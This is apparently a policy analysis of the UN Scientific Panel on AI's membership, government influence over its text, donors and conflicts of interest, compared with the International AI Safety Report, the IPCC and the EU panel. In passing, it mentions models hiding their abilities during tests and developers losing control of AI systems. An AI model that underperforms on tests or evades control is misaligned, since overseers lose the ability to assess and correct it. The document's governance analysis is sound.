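The Panel's claim to geographical breadth is fairly strong. Its members are nationals of 37 countries, 17 of which, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Pakistan and South Africa, have no nominee on the Safety Report's 2026 advisory panel. None of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 Safety Report lists an affiliation in Africa or Latin America.

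Nationality is an imperfect guide to where people work, though. Four of the eight African members have posts in Europe or North America. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, for example, teaches at Princeton, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich. Eight members hold a post at a university in the United States, but only two of them count as American. The limit of two members per nationality therefore restrains American influence less than it appears to. It also lets the Panel draw on American laboratories and networks that a strict quota by workplace would have excluded.

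The Panel's weakest point is its range of disciplines. About four in five members come from computing or engineering, although many apply their expertise to other subjects, such as health or the environment. The Panel has a working group on economic implications, but the only member whose biography describes a career in economics is Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of GIC, the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund. He now leads the development of a language model for Southeast Asia. Computer scientists can read a labour market study, but they are less likely to know which of its assumptions economists dispute.

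A large majority of computer scientists does not guarantee expertise on the frontier either. On a strict count, three of the 40 work mainly on frontier systems or their safety:

- Yoshua Bengio, who is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety;
- Maximilian Nickel, who leads research at Meta on the alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI (alignment means making systems behave as intended);
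- Qinghua Lu, who works on responsible AI at CSIRO, the Australian national science agency, and contributes to national and international safety efforts.

A looser count would reach six by adding Teo, Silvio Savarese and Joëlle Barral. Savarese, of Salesforce, specialises in generative AI and agents. Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, but her biography emphasises healthcare. The biographies are only a few lines long and probably leave out relevant work. Hoda Heidari's, for instance, does not mention safety, though she helped write two editions of the Safety Report.

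Even six out of 40 is a small share for a panel whose first report was mainly about general-purpose AI. The number is easier to defend given the panel's full mandate, which ranges from agriculture to child safety. Frontier specialists would have had little to contribute on most of those subjects. But when the members discuss whether developers could lose control of an AI system, most of them must rely on a few colleagues and on outside literature.

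### The people who worked for both bodies

Five of the UN Panel's 40 members have also had a named role in at least one edition of the Safety Report.

| Member | Role in the Safety Report | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior Adviser | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior Adviser | 2025, 2026 |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer | 2024, 2025 |
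| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel | 2024, 2025 |

Ravindran was still India's nominee in July 2025, while the team was working on the 2026 edition. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was also the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, starting with the interim report.

The other 35 members of the UN Panel have no listed role in the Safety Report, so the two groups are mostly made up of different people. The most important overlap is in leadership, since Bengio has a leading role in both bodies. The UN Panel also drew on the Safety Report for its own report.

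Agreement between the two reports therefore gives a government more support for a conclusion than one report would, but less than two independent reports would. On the loss of control over AI systems, the UN Panel's agreement shows that 35 more people accepted the conclusion, or at least did not refuse to sign, but few of them had the specialist knowledge to test it. The evidence behind a conclusion is a better sign of separate judgement. The UN Panel's agreement adds something if the Panel cites original studies that the Safety Report did not use, but little if it relies on the Safety Report itself.

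Disagreement between the two texts would be more revealing, because Bengio would have put his name to both. It would mean that either the evidence had changed in the meantime or his colleagues on the UN Panel had persuaded or outvoted him.

To eliminate the overlap, the UN would have had to exclude the people who already knew how to produce an international assessment of AI, and the Panel was short of time. But if Bengio had been an ordinary member instead of co-chair, he could have given the same advice and the two bodies would have looked more separate.

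### Broad representation or a specialist panel

The usual argument for a broad panel is that governments will trust its findings more if people from their own region helped write them. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from Fudan University in China, makes this argument. It cites a UN figure that 118 countries have taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance, and presents the Panel as a way to give all countries the same factual baseline.

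Representation may improve the assessment itself as well as its reception, and this scientific argument for it seems stronger. Whether an AI tool helps patients depends on local languages, clinics and referral systems, and people who have worked with these are more likely to know the relevant evidence. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, may know of failures that were never reported in the journals that researchers at Stanford read.

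Critics can reply that nationality is a crude guide to such knowledge. A Senegalese professor at Princeton may know less about clinics in Dakar than a French doctor who works there. The Panel also has only forty seats, and 156 UN member states have no national on it. Nor did broad membership secure the support of the United States, which voted against the list even though it included two Americans.

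These points weaken the argument but don't defeat it. Emigrants often keep working ties to their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for instance, is a professor in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. The US government stayed unconvinced, but 117 other governments voted for the list.

The argument for a smaller specialist body is that the subject is difficult. An expert can't judge whether a model hid its abilities during a test without knowing how such tests work and how they fail. A dozen people with that knowledge could meet at short notice and would not need to explain the basics to one another. They would also have less reason to settle on wording that no one objects to.

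In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a specialist panel of 60 independent experts to support the EU's AI law, according to ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers. The panel advises on general-purpose AI, including its systemic risks and how to evaluate models. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. It has more members than the UN Panel but a much narrower task, which suggests that a panel's focus matters more than its size.

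One objection to specialists is that they form a small community and may share the same blind spots. The chair of the EU panel, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also informally reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. If the UN had filled its Panel from the same circle, governments would have even fewer separate opinions to compare. Specialists on frontier models would also be poor judges of much of the UN Panel's remit, such as the effect of chatbots on children. Their defenders can answer that a specialist group could assess frontier models and leave the rest to others, which is roughly what the Safety Report has done since it narrowed its scope.

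The UN could also keep its broad Panel and add specialists to the working groups. Before governments had settled the Panel's rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed admitting up to three experts with industry ties to each working group, along with advisory councils for industry and civil society. With the present seven working groups, that would add up to 21 experts. The proposal would bring in people with inside knowledge of frontier systems, but it would also add members with a stake in the findings.

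The resolution gives the Panel less than this, but it does let the Panel consult outside experts informally. That is probably enough to fill gaps during the current term. In the open call for the next term, the UN could name the disciplines the Panel lacks, beginning with labour economics and biosecurity. With 65 applicants for every seat, it should be able to find some of those specialists while keeping the Panel's geographical balance.

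## What governments can change in the text

Governments can influence an assessment by setting its mandate, choosing its experts, amending its text or blocking its publication. The fewer of these powers they hold, the more independent the assessment is. None of the bodies compared here is completely independent in this sense, because governments asked for the work.

The powers to amend and to block deserve the most suspicion, because readers can tell that a government has changed a sentence only if someone has kept the earlier draft. A narrowed mandate is easier to detect, since anyone can read the terms and see what is missing.

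| Power | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the mandate | Governments agree the scope, outline and budget of each report | Governments set the original terms, and the Chair decides the scope within them | The General Assembly set the terms, and the members choose topics within them |
| Choose the experts | Governments nominate, and a bureau that they elect selects | The Chair chooses the writers, and governments name the advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them |
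| Amend the text | Governments, for the summary | The Chair, after governments comment | The members |
| Block publication | Any government can hold up the summary | No government | No government |

Governments can still greatly affect a report by setting its mandate. For example, they limited the UN Panel to the non-military domain, so its report cannot cover autonomous weapons, whatever the evidence.

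### How governments approve an IPCC summary

The IPCC is an organisation of states. Their representatives meet in plenary and elect a bureau of climate experts to oversee the work, while scientists write the reports. Three working groups each produce one volume of a full assessment, and each volume has a summary for policymakers. The IPCC (2013) lays down these steps in its procedures:

1. **Scoping.** Experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget.
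2. **Authors.** Governments and observer organisations send in names. The working group's bureau selects the authors from these lists and can add other experts known for their publications.
3. **Expert review.** Outside experts comment on the first draft for at least six weeks. Governments receive a copy for information.
4. **Government and expert review.** Both groups comment on a revised draft and on the first version of the summary, for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments.
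5. **Final comments.** Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.
6. **Approval.** Government representatives in the working group go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. They also accept the chapters underneath.
7. **Acceptance by the full plenary.** The IPCC as a whole accepts the result and notes any substantial disagreements. It cannot change a summary that a working group has approved.

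Governments approve the summary by discussing and agreeing on every line. They accept the chapters as a whole, meaning they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed and agreed on them line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters' content, and the cover must describe the volume as accepted "but not approved in detail".

Governments' wording in the summary can still lead to changes in the chapters. Apart from minor edits, lead authors may change the chapters after acceptance only to make them consistent with the summary, and they must list these changes in writing. Authors also advise governments during approval to keep the summary consistent with the chapters.

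The IPCC partly makes up for this by publishing the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is final. The comments it released on its 2014 summary about limiting climate change, for instance, include a submission from the Chinese government.

### The figures that governments deleted in Berlin

Representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve that summary. *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), from the think tank IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes their six days of talks in detail.

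The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had grown. The authors said that income was the most important determinant of a country's emissions among the indicators they had assessed. Several developing countries objected, partly on scientific grounds. For example, they said that sorting countries by their income at a single point in time would bias the results. They also called the issue highly political, because negotiators would use the summary in talks on a new climate agreement. The Third Pole, a news site, cited newspaper reports that these countries feared the graphs would help industrialised countries reframe the debate over who should bear the burden. Rich countries objected to other passages.

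A smaller group of delegates discussed the matter for three days. On the last day, the authors offered to keep roughly the same four groups but confine the word "income" to a footnote. Several countries rejected this too. Governments then deleted four figures or parts of figures, two whole paragraphs and part of a third. One country suggested at least pointing readers to the relevant chapters, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this, and governments also deleted two existing chapter references.

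The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, compared the approved summary with a leaked draft and noted that the missing material was still in the full report's 16 chapters, although the summary is the part most people see.

The approved summary still names economic and population growth as the most important drivers of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin therefore slightly overstates the change when it says that the finding that income had been the key driver of emissions growth was lost. But the summary no longer showed ministers which groups of countries that growth had come from, which was what the negotiators were about to argue over.

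Governments also improved the summary in places. Saudi Arabia opposed a sentence that attributed about 75% of the recent growth in emissions to energy supply and industry, while several European governments defended it. The compromise gave each sector its own figure: 47% for energy supply, 30% for industry, 11% for transport and 3% for buildings. The new text was more detailed than the draft and still attributed about three-quarters of the growth to energy supply and industry.

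### The argument for approval

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that governments cannot easily disown what they have approved. This argument has four premises:

- The governments whose decisions matter most take part.
- A government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to deny later.
- The sentences that survive are still accurate and informative.
- Governments go on to use the text, for example in negotiations, where agreed facts save them an argument.

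All four were plausible for climate change in 2014. Most of the world's governments were present, including the largest emitters, and they were preparing to negotiate the agreement they hoped to adopt in Paris the following year.

One objection is delay. The approval session takes about a week, but the rounds of review before it take much longer. The IPCC's minimum periods for these rounds (which governments can agree to shorten) add up to 22 weeks, not counting the time authors need to revise their drafts. The UN Panel had only 17 weeks between its first meeting and the publication of its report. An annual AI assessment could fit in a week of approval more easily than five months of review.

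Critics also object to dilution. The draft discussed in Berlin stated that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 billion tonnes out of 2,000 billion, had occurred in the last 40 years. China questioned the high confidence attached to this statement. In the approved version, "more than half" became "about half" and the tonnages disappeared. The loss was small, since delegates noted that readers could work out the numbers from the sentences that followed. But dozens of such changes can weaken a summary considerably, even if each is too minor to dispute in public.

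Approval requires consensus, which gives each government a veto. A minority of governments could therefore remove the income figures, even though the European Union, the United States, Mexico, Madagascar and others regretted the decision. The authors could do little about it. Authors can dissociate themselves from a text, as some did after similar changes to a summary for the IPCC's second assessment in the 1990s, but this protects their reputations without restoring the passage.

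### Which premises hold for AI

The premise about participation is the weakest when applied to AI. Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, so each government's approval of a climate summary has some value. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. China takes part in both assessments, but the United States has left the Safety Report's advisory panel and voted against the UN Panel's members. An AI summary approved without the United States would lack the support of the government with the most influence over those developers.

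If the United States took part, the IPCC's rule would give it and China a veto each, and both would have companies to protect. If a draft compared how thoroughly developers in different countries test their models for dangerous capabilities, the government whose companies compared poorly could insist on deleting the comparison, and it could probably find a respectable scientific reason. In Berlin, IPCC authors had a large peer-reviewed literature behind them and still lost. Experts defending a judgement about a few inconclusive tests would have less evidence to support them.

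It is also unclear how far approval binds a government. In Berlin, the American delegates argued for keeping the references to the deleted material, then joined the consensus on the summary. The United States still left the Paris agreement in January 2026. A government can leave a treaty without denying the science, and approval may have made denial slightly more embarrassing. But the officials who approve a text cannot commit their successors to acting on it.

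Whether the text left after government deletions would be informative enough depends on the report. When governments delete a finding from an IPCC summary, it remains in the chapters. The UN Panel's preliminary report doesn't summarize a longer one, so a deleted finding would be lost. Governments could approve the executive summary of the Safety Report with less risk of losing findings, because the chapters would still contain the evidence.

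Governments are not negotiating an AI treaty that resembles the Paris agreement. The closest provision in the UN General Assembly resolution is for the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. If these consultations led to binding negotiations, an approved text would become more valuable, and governments would have more reason to edit it, as they did in Berlin.

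Governments would currently gain little from approving an AI assessment line by line, and experts could lose a lot. The case for approval would be stronger if the United States returned and the UN Panel published a longer report that could keep whatever governments cut from the summary.

### The United Kingdom's hold on the Safety Report

When the UK government published the principles for the Safety Report in February 2024, it said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them, but it did not copy the IPCC's approval session. Under the procedures published with the principles, the Chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording.

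Under the procedures, when governments' nominees disagree, the Chair and the Secretariat first try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can ask for their view to appear in a footnote or an appendix. These procedures applied to the interim report and the first full edition, but the UK's notice about Bengio and his advisory panel still presented them as current in July 2025, when work on the second edition had begun.

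On paper, this is stronger protection than IPCC authors have, but the UK's other roles raise doubts about it. The UK commissioned Bengio, its AI Security Institute supplies most of the Secretariat, and the Crown owns the report. A British minister also wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, as did an Indian minister.

The Crown's ownership of the text probably matters least. Bengio and colleagues published the 2026 edition under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone reuse it, so the Crown could do little to suppress a finding after publication.

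The Secretariat is more directly involved in the wording. Under the 2024 procedures, it collates the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. An official who condenses comments from 30 governments could make an objection look more or less widely shared than it is, without editing the report itself. The UK also has a nominee on the panel, so British officials help to process comments that include their own government's. A Secretariat with no stake in the comments would avoid any question of abuse, though the current arrangement doesn't mean that any has occurred.

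Some evidence suggests that governments do not control the text, though most of it comes from people with an interest in saying so. The writing team claims full discretion over the content. The UK government went further on its page for the January 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, stating that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This can't be literally true, because governments' nominees gave feedback and, according to the same page, the writers considered all the feedback they received and used it where needed. The UK presumably meant that no government could force a change.

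The American refusal to sign the 2026 edition is better evidence. The report came out without a powerful government's signature, which suggests that governments cannot block it. The refusal does not show whether the UK could, because the United States, unlike the UK, did not employ any of the Secretariat.

No case like the one in Berlin has come to light for the Safety Report, and it would be surprising if one had. The Berlin deletions are well known because reporters followed the talks and someone leaked a draft, and the IPCC publishes its drafts and comments anyway. The Safety Report's team publishes neither, so outsiders have nothing to compare with the final text. The most visible change between editions, the narrower scope of 2026, came after what Bengio calls "extensive consultation", though he does not say in his foreword whether the team consulted governments.

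The UK's main power is over the next edition, because it could stop paying for the staff. In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the Secretariat until a suitable long-term international home had been agreed, and confirmed Bengio as Chair for that year only. Discussions at the UN and among national AI safety institutes were supposed to inform the choice. A year later, the Secretariat still had the same British host, although the report had moved from the government's website to its own. A new host would reduce the UK's influence, but if it were an international organisation, its member governments might want the right to approve what it publishes.

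### What governments left open at the UN

Governments also have no formal right to change the UN Panel's text. The UN General Assembly asked the Panel to "present" its annual report at the Global Dialogue, and the resolution contains no approval step. Governments can still complain about a finding or ask for more attention to a subject when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how governments arrived at this arrangement in his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted a channel for governments to give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, along with a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke calls the proposed link "tenuous", though negotiators for the richer countries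 might have described it differently.

The resolution gives the developing countries only part of what they wanted. Governments can nominate experts, but they got no standing channel for guidance.

The lack of rules of procedure has helped the experts so far, because the members' sign-off rule gives governments no role. But the members control the text partly because the resolution does not mention government approval, and governments could soon change that. They may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, about four months after the second annual report is due, and could add an approval step then. Members who want the Panel renewed will know this while they are writing.

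Governments found it easier to agree that UN staff should not advise on the report's content or the Panel's working methods. This was because several UN agencies have mandates that cover AI and, Oweke reports, compete for these mandates as donor money shrinks. Some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates and weaken another agency's, or interpret rules to suit themselves.

This rivalry was also the background to the agencies' dispute over where the secretariat should be based, and to the decision to draw its staff from across the UN. With several rival agencies involved, no single one can easily steer the report, but each has a reason to want its own subject in it.

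### The Oxford proposal and what governments adopted

Four months before governments adopted the resolution, the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed giving states a formal but limited say over the text of the panel's reports. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a response to the first draft of the resolution (the "zero draft"), called for a council of 40 member states beside a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to governments or industry.

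| | Zero draft, March 2025 | Oxford proposal, April 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 seats | Advisers serving in a personal capacity | Member states | Experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Separate expert committee | 20 members | 15 to 20 members | None |
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General proposes, and the council approves | The Secretary-General proposes, and the General Assembly appoints |
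| Working groups | The expert committee decides | Four, fixed in advance | The Panel decides |

Under the Oxford proposal, experts would write the annual report and their wording would stand by default. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but two-thirds of the council would have to support each amendment to the text. If the council could not reach consensus on the finished report, approval would require the same majority. Morse and colleagues expected states to publicise and use a report they had helped to approve. They chose a vote over the IPCC's consensus rule mainly because an annual schedule leaves little time to resolve deadlocks.

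The Berlin dispute might have ended differently under this rule. The objectors would have needed 27 of 40 votes to delete the income figures, and they might have fallen short, since Madagascar and Mexico were among the countries that regretted the deletion. In that case, the figures would have stayed in the text, and the objectors could have recorded their objections in footnotes.

The numbers look less reassuring for AI. Oweke's bloc of 134 countries makes up 69% of the UN's membership. In a council with the same proportions, it would have held about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it needed to rewrite any sentence. The bloc's members seldom agree on everything, and Morse and colleagues wanted the leading AI countries to have seats by custom. Still, richer countries that opposed any channel for government influence were unlikely to welcome a council on which they could lose every vote.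 Some veto power would also have remained, because any 14 states together could have withheld approval of the whole report.

Votes also suit some decisions better than others. Morse and colleagues based their model partly on the UN's civil aviation agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose governing boards of 36 and 35 states oversee technical work. The atomic agency's board, for example, approves safety standards. States can reasonably vote on how strict a standard should be, since that is partly a choice about acceptable risk, but 27 votes would not settle a factual question such as whether AI models help novices to build weapons.

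Governments merged the two bodies. They kept 40 seats, gave them all to individual experts and left out the council of states. The result is closer to what Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), at Umeå University in Sweden, recommended in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*. They proposed a panel of 35 to 50 experts, with no role for governments in approving its reports. They also wanted a scientific advisory board to oversee the panel and review its work. Governments gave themselves no role in the text, but they did not adopt the advisory board or appoint any other reviewer.

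The Panel could adopt the footnote of dissent, which the Safety Report's procedures already allow. It could invite governments to respond to the final text by a fixed date and publish their responses in an online annex, so the report would stay short even if all 193 governments objected. A government that rejected a finding would have to say which one and why, and the experts would not have to change the text.

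## Independence from companies, funders and the experts' own causes

Companies and donors have a stake in what an assessment of AI concludes, and so do experts who campaign for particular policies. A developer may lose customers if the writers call its safety tests weak, and a safety charity may find it easier to raise money if the writers call the danger serious.

### Interests, opinions and the usual remedies

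A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could bias an expert's judgement or appear to bias it. An economist who owns shares in an AI developer has a conflict of interest even if she has no view on regulation. Having a known opinion is different, because an expert who has argued for years that AI will cause mass unemployment may gain nothing if readers believe him.

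The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, treats conflicts of interest and bias separately in the policy for its own study panels, *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*. Under the policy, an academy nominating an expert should ask whether the expert, or any organisation where they hold a position, could profit "financially or otherwise" from the panel's conclusions. To check for bias, it should ask whether the expert has taken a position that casts doubt on their ability to respect other views. Panel members sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts of interest, but the statement does not cover bias, which the network considers too subjective to judge.

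There are three common remedies for a conflict of interest.

| Remedy | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: the expert declares the interest | Lets colleagues or readers allow for it | Remove the interest, or show how far it affected the text |
| Recusal: the expert sits out the affected discussions and decisions | Keeps the expert's knowledge for everything else | Help much when the interest touches most of the report |
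| Exclusion: nobody with the interest can join | Keeps the interest out of the drafting | Replace the knowledge that the expert would have brought |

These remedies work poorly for opinions. Most people who know a lot about AI have opinions about it, so excluding them all would leave few experts. It is better to balance their views, and the InterAcademy Partnership accepts that a panel may need one strongly held view to offset another.

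### What UN Panel members have to declare

The disclosure rule became stricter while governments negotiated it. In the second revision of the draft resolution, the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". In the final text, the UN General Assembly required disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term, but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". The rule still covers interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", so a careful candidate would declare a potential conflict, but others could leave out a connection that merely looks bad.

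The preliminary report and the members' official biographies do not include the declarations. Neither the resolution nor the UN's FAQ contains a promise to publish them, names anyone to assess them, or explains what happens if someone finds a conflict.

The European Union's delegate asked about this in June 2026, noting that many members had ties to major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa listed several safeguards in her reply, which UN Transcripts records:

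- disclosures that continue throughout the term;
- confidentiality arrangements;
- limited roles for support staff;
- strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents.

She said that when members worry about undue influence, they raise it and are "very transparent about it among the panel". She did not mention publication, recusal or removal. The members therefore seem to judge one another, which is awkward because they must write together for three years.

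Members also have the legal status of UN experts on mission. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government "or other source", and UN regulations on conduct and accountability apply to them. The promise would cover an order from an employer, but a company researcher can know which findings would embarrass the company without being given an order.

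The UN does not pay Panel members either, according to its *Open Call for Candidates*, so they depend on other income. A company that lets an employee do Panel work during office hours is in effect paying for part of the report.

### The Panel's donors

In the preliminary report, the Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund, for their financial and in-kind contributions. It says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without this support.

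This dependence goes back to the resolution, in which the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to contribute voluntarily. It required donations to be public but did not bar AI developers from donating. No developer appears on the first list of donors. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings like the one in Madrid.

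Publishing the donors' names lets readers see that no developer paid. Without the amounts, though, they can't tell whether the four donors gave similar sums or one paid for almost everything. Relying on one donor would be more worrying, because the Panel might not be able to afford to lose it.

### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that outsiders cannot verify the Panel's independence, and that the Panel had asked for trust it had not yet earned. They do not claim that anyone has captured the Panel, and they do not doubt the integrity of its prominent members.

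They assume that the Panel's value depends on independence from both industry and governments, and they say that neither the report nor the documents about the Panel's organisation addresses either kind of independence. The second claim goes too far, because governments made disclosure compulsory, the members promised to take no instructions, and the United Nations states that the Panel's findings don't need UN approval. But these are mostly promises, and outsiders have little means of checking whether members keep them.

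The premise about money and personal interests is better supported. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel named its donors but did not give amounts or conditions, or distinguish money from in-kind help. They also note that it published no declarations of interest from individual members. Ressa had described the Panel's safeguards three weeks earlier, but her description does not resolve this objection, because only insiders can see most of those safeguards in operation.

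The critics also think the Panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and so mirrored the research agendas of some of its best-known members. The report's structure only partly supports this. Of the eight headings in its chapter on the evidence, two concern the unequal spread of AI between countries and languages, and another concerns human rights. Bengio had also told the General Assembly that the whole Panel chose the themes of its working groups. But the Panel's account of its process does not explain how it ranked the risks, so readers cannot rule out that the ranking reflects who took part.

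The critics also object that the Panel smoothed over disagreements, relied on evidence from developers whose self-assessment it criticises, and undervalued existing rules such as the EU's AI Act. All three are problems of method that could arise even on a panel with no conflicts of interest.

To protect the Panel's independence, Tucker and colleagues recommend:

- publishing every member's interests, and the amounts and conditions of every donation;
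- a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal;
- pooled funding, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output;
- a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat.

They assign these tasks to member states and the UN Secretariat. Pooled funding needs donors to agree, but the members could publish their own declarations without waiting for anyone.

Such disclosures take little space. In a short note at the end of their article, the critics disclose that Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel and that their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, add that they too have received money from the Omidyar Network.

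### A Google DeepMind executive among the authors

Joëlle Barral is senior director for research and engineering at Google DeepMind, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Her employer develops some of the systems the UN Panel assesses. She would have to answer yes to the question on the InterAcademy Partnership's checklist about organisations that could profit from a panel's conclusions.

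The Council on Foreign Relations counts four Panel members with primary positions at big US technology companies, presumably Barral and the members from Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. During the negotiations, governments widely agreed that the Panel needed protection from such companies. The rule they adopted still allows up to two employees of each developer to be members, though it bars UN employees.

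Barral's job is public, so a declaration would add only details such as shares or bonuses, but it could reveal more about other members. According to their UN biographies, Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and Vukosi Marivate, a professor in Pretoria, co-founded Lelapa AI. The biographies don't include whether either still has a financial interest. University researchers may also have company grants that aren't listed in their biographies.

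Recusal would suit Barral better than disclosure alone, if the Panel defined it carefully. She could sit out the drafting on market concentration, since Google is one of the few companies that have trained frontier models, but recusal would also need to cover passages favourable to Google. The first scientific success in the Panel's executive summary is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. Almost any panel would have chosen this example, and nothing suggests that Barral proposed it, but a published note that she had taken no part in that passage would settle whether she influenced it.

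General-purpose AI is the report's main topic, so recusing her from everything about it would in effect exclude her. The Panel would lose someone who knows how a large developer works and, judging by her biography, how AI performs in healthcare. She is also only one of 40 members and cannot veto a finding. It seems right to limit her recusal to a few passages where her employer has an obvious stake.

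Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated as an expert, partly because of his role at Sberbank, a state-owned Russian bank. The UN meeting record paraphrases Ukraine's delegate as saying that Neznamov managed the bank, which seems to overstate his position as a managing director. Nobody had the job of judging conflicts of interest. A committee with that job could have checked the claim and decided whether recusal was enough.

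### Eighteen companies as reviewers

The 2026 Safety Report lists no major AI developer among its writers' affiliations, but it credits 18 companies with reviewing the draft. They include leading developers such as Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms and the consultancy Deloitte.

In effect, the Safety Report excludes developers from writing and then asks them for comments. This is a good compromise, because a company can correct a mistake about its model without deciding how the report describes the risk. The company is the best source on whether the writers have cited a test of an old version, but its opinion that a paragraph sounds alarmist deserves less weight than a disinterested reviewer's.

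Some companies benefit from stronger wording. A consultancy can sell more advice if a worrying report leads to new rules, and a developer with expensive safeguards may welcome criticism of a rival's. Comparing comments from several competitors may therefore reveal some of their bias. This is less likely where all developers want the same thing, such as a generous description of voluntary safety commitments.

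The list also omits the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models the Safety Report covers. DeepSeek may have declined an invitation, or the team may not have sent one. Its absence made errors about its models more likely to go uncorrected.

Publishing the comments would help, with trade secrets blacked out if necessary, and company comments should carry the company's name. Anonymity can protect a government official who wants to speak frankly, but readers need to know when a company is defending its own product. The team could also add employers to its list of 71 informal reviewers, which gives only names, so that readers could see whether any work for a developer.

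### A chair with a cause

Besides leading both bodies, Bengio is co-president of the AI safety non-profit LawZero and argues publicly for particular policies. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

His support for a pause is an opinion. Governments could easily have known about it when they backed him as Chair that November, and readers who disagree can allow for it. His position at LawZero also gives him an interest in what the report concludes. If governments conclude that developers may lose control of AI systems, they may spend more on research to prevent it, and LawZero could benefit. Many university laboratories could benefit in the same way, but few of their directors have final say over an international report.

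Disclosure is a partial safeguard, and the Safety Report lists LawZero among Bengio's affiliations. A fuller declaration would name LawZero's main funders and any grants it is seeking from governments that use the report. Recusal is harder because Bengio, as Chair, has ultimate responsibility for the whole report, including the 2026 edition's eight pages on loss of control. He could still leave the final wording of those pages to the two lead writers and announce this in advance.

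The UN Panel is better protected, because the other 39 members can outvote him, but it is less protected against a cause that its leaders share. Ressa is also an advocate, for press freedom and against online disinformation, and she told the General Assembly that the world was in an "information Armageddon". Both co-chairs said that some of their remarks that day were personal opinions, which is good practice, though delegates may miss the distinction.

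Giving one of Bengio's two posts to someone with different views would bring more balance and lose little knowledge. Excluding him from both bodies would lose more than it gained, partly because a chair with no public opinion on AI might still have one they hadn't shared.

### The European and climate panels

The EU's scientific panel under the AI Act combines all three remedies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), its experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They also make public declarations of interests. The panel's chair and secretariat consider possible conflicts when assigning tasks, so an expert with a narrower conflict can stay on the panel and work on something else.

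The EU has more reason to be strict about independence than a body that only publishes assessments. The EU's panel can send the authorities a formal alert about a model if a simple majority of its members agree, and the alert may have serious consequences for the provider. Employees of the provider or its competitors should not vote on such an alert. No UN Panel finding affects a company so directly.

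The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy after an outside review in 2010. According to Tucker and colleagues, disclosures are confidential and a standing committee reviews them. The IPCC has therefore settled who judges conflicts of interest, which the UN Panel leaves open. But outsiders can't read the declarations, so they have to trust the committee. At the European Medicines Agency, anyone can search a database of individual members' declaration forms.

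Secrecy can encourage disclosure, because an expert may be more willing to tell a committee about a spouse's job or investments than to publish them. The UN Panel could publish members' jobs, grants, company roles and large shareholdings, and have them disclose family matters only to a small committee. The committee could publish its decisions on recusal without giving private details.

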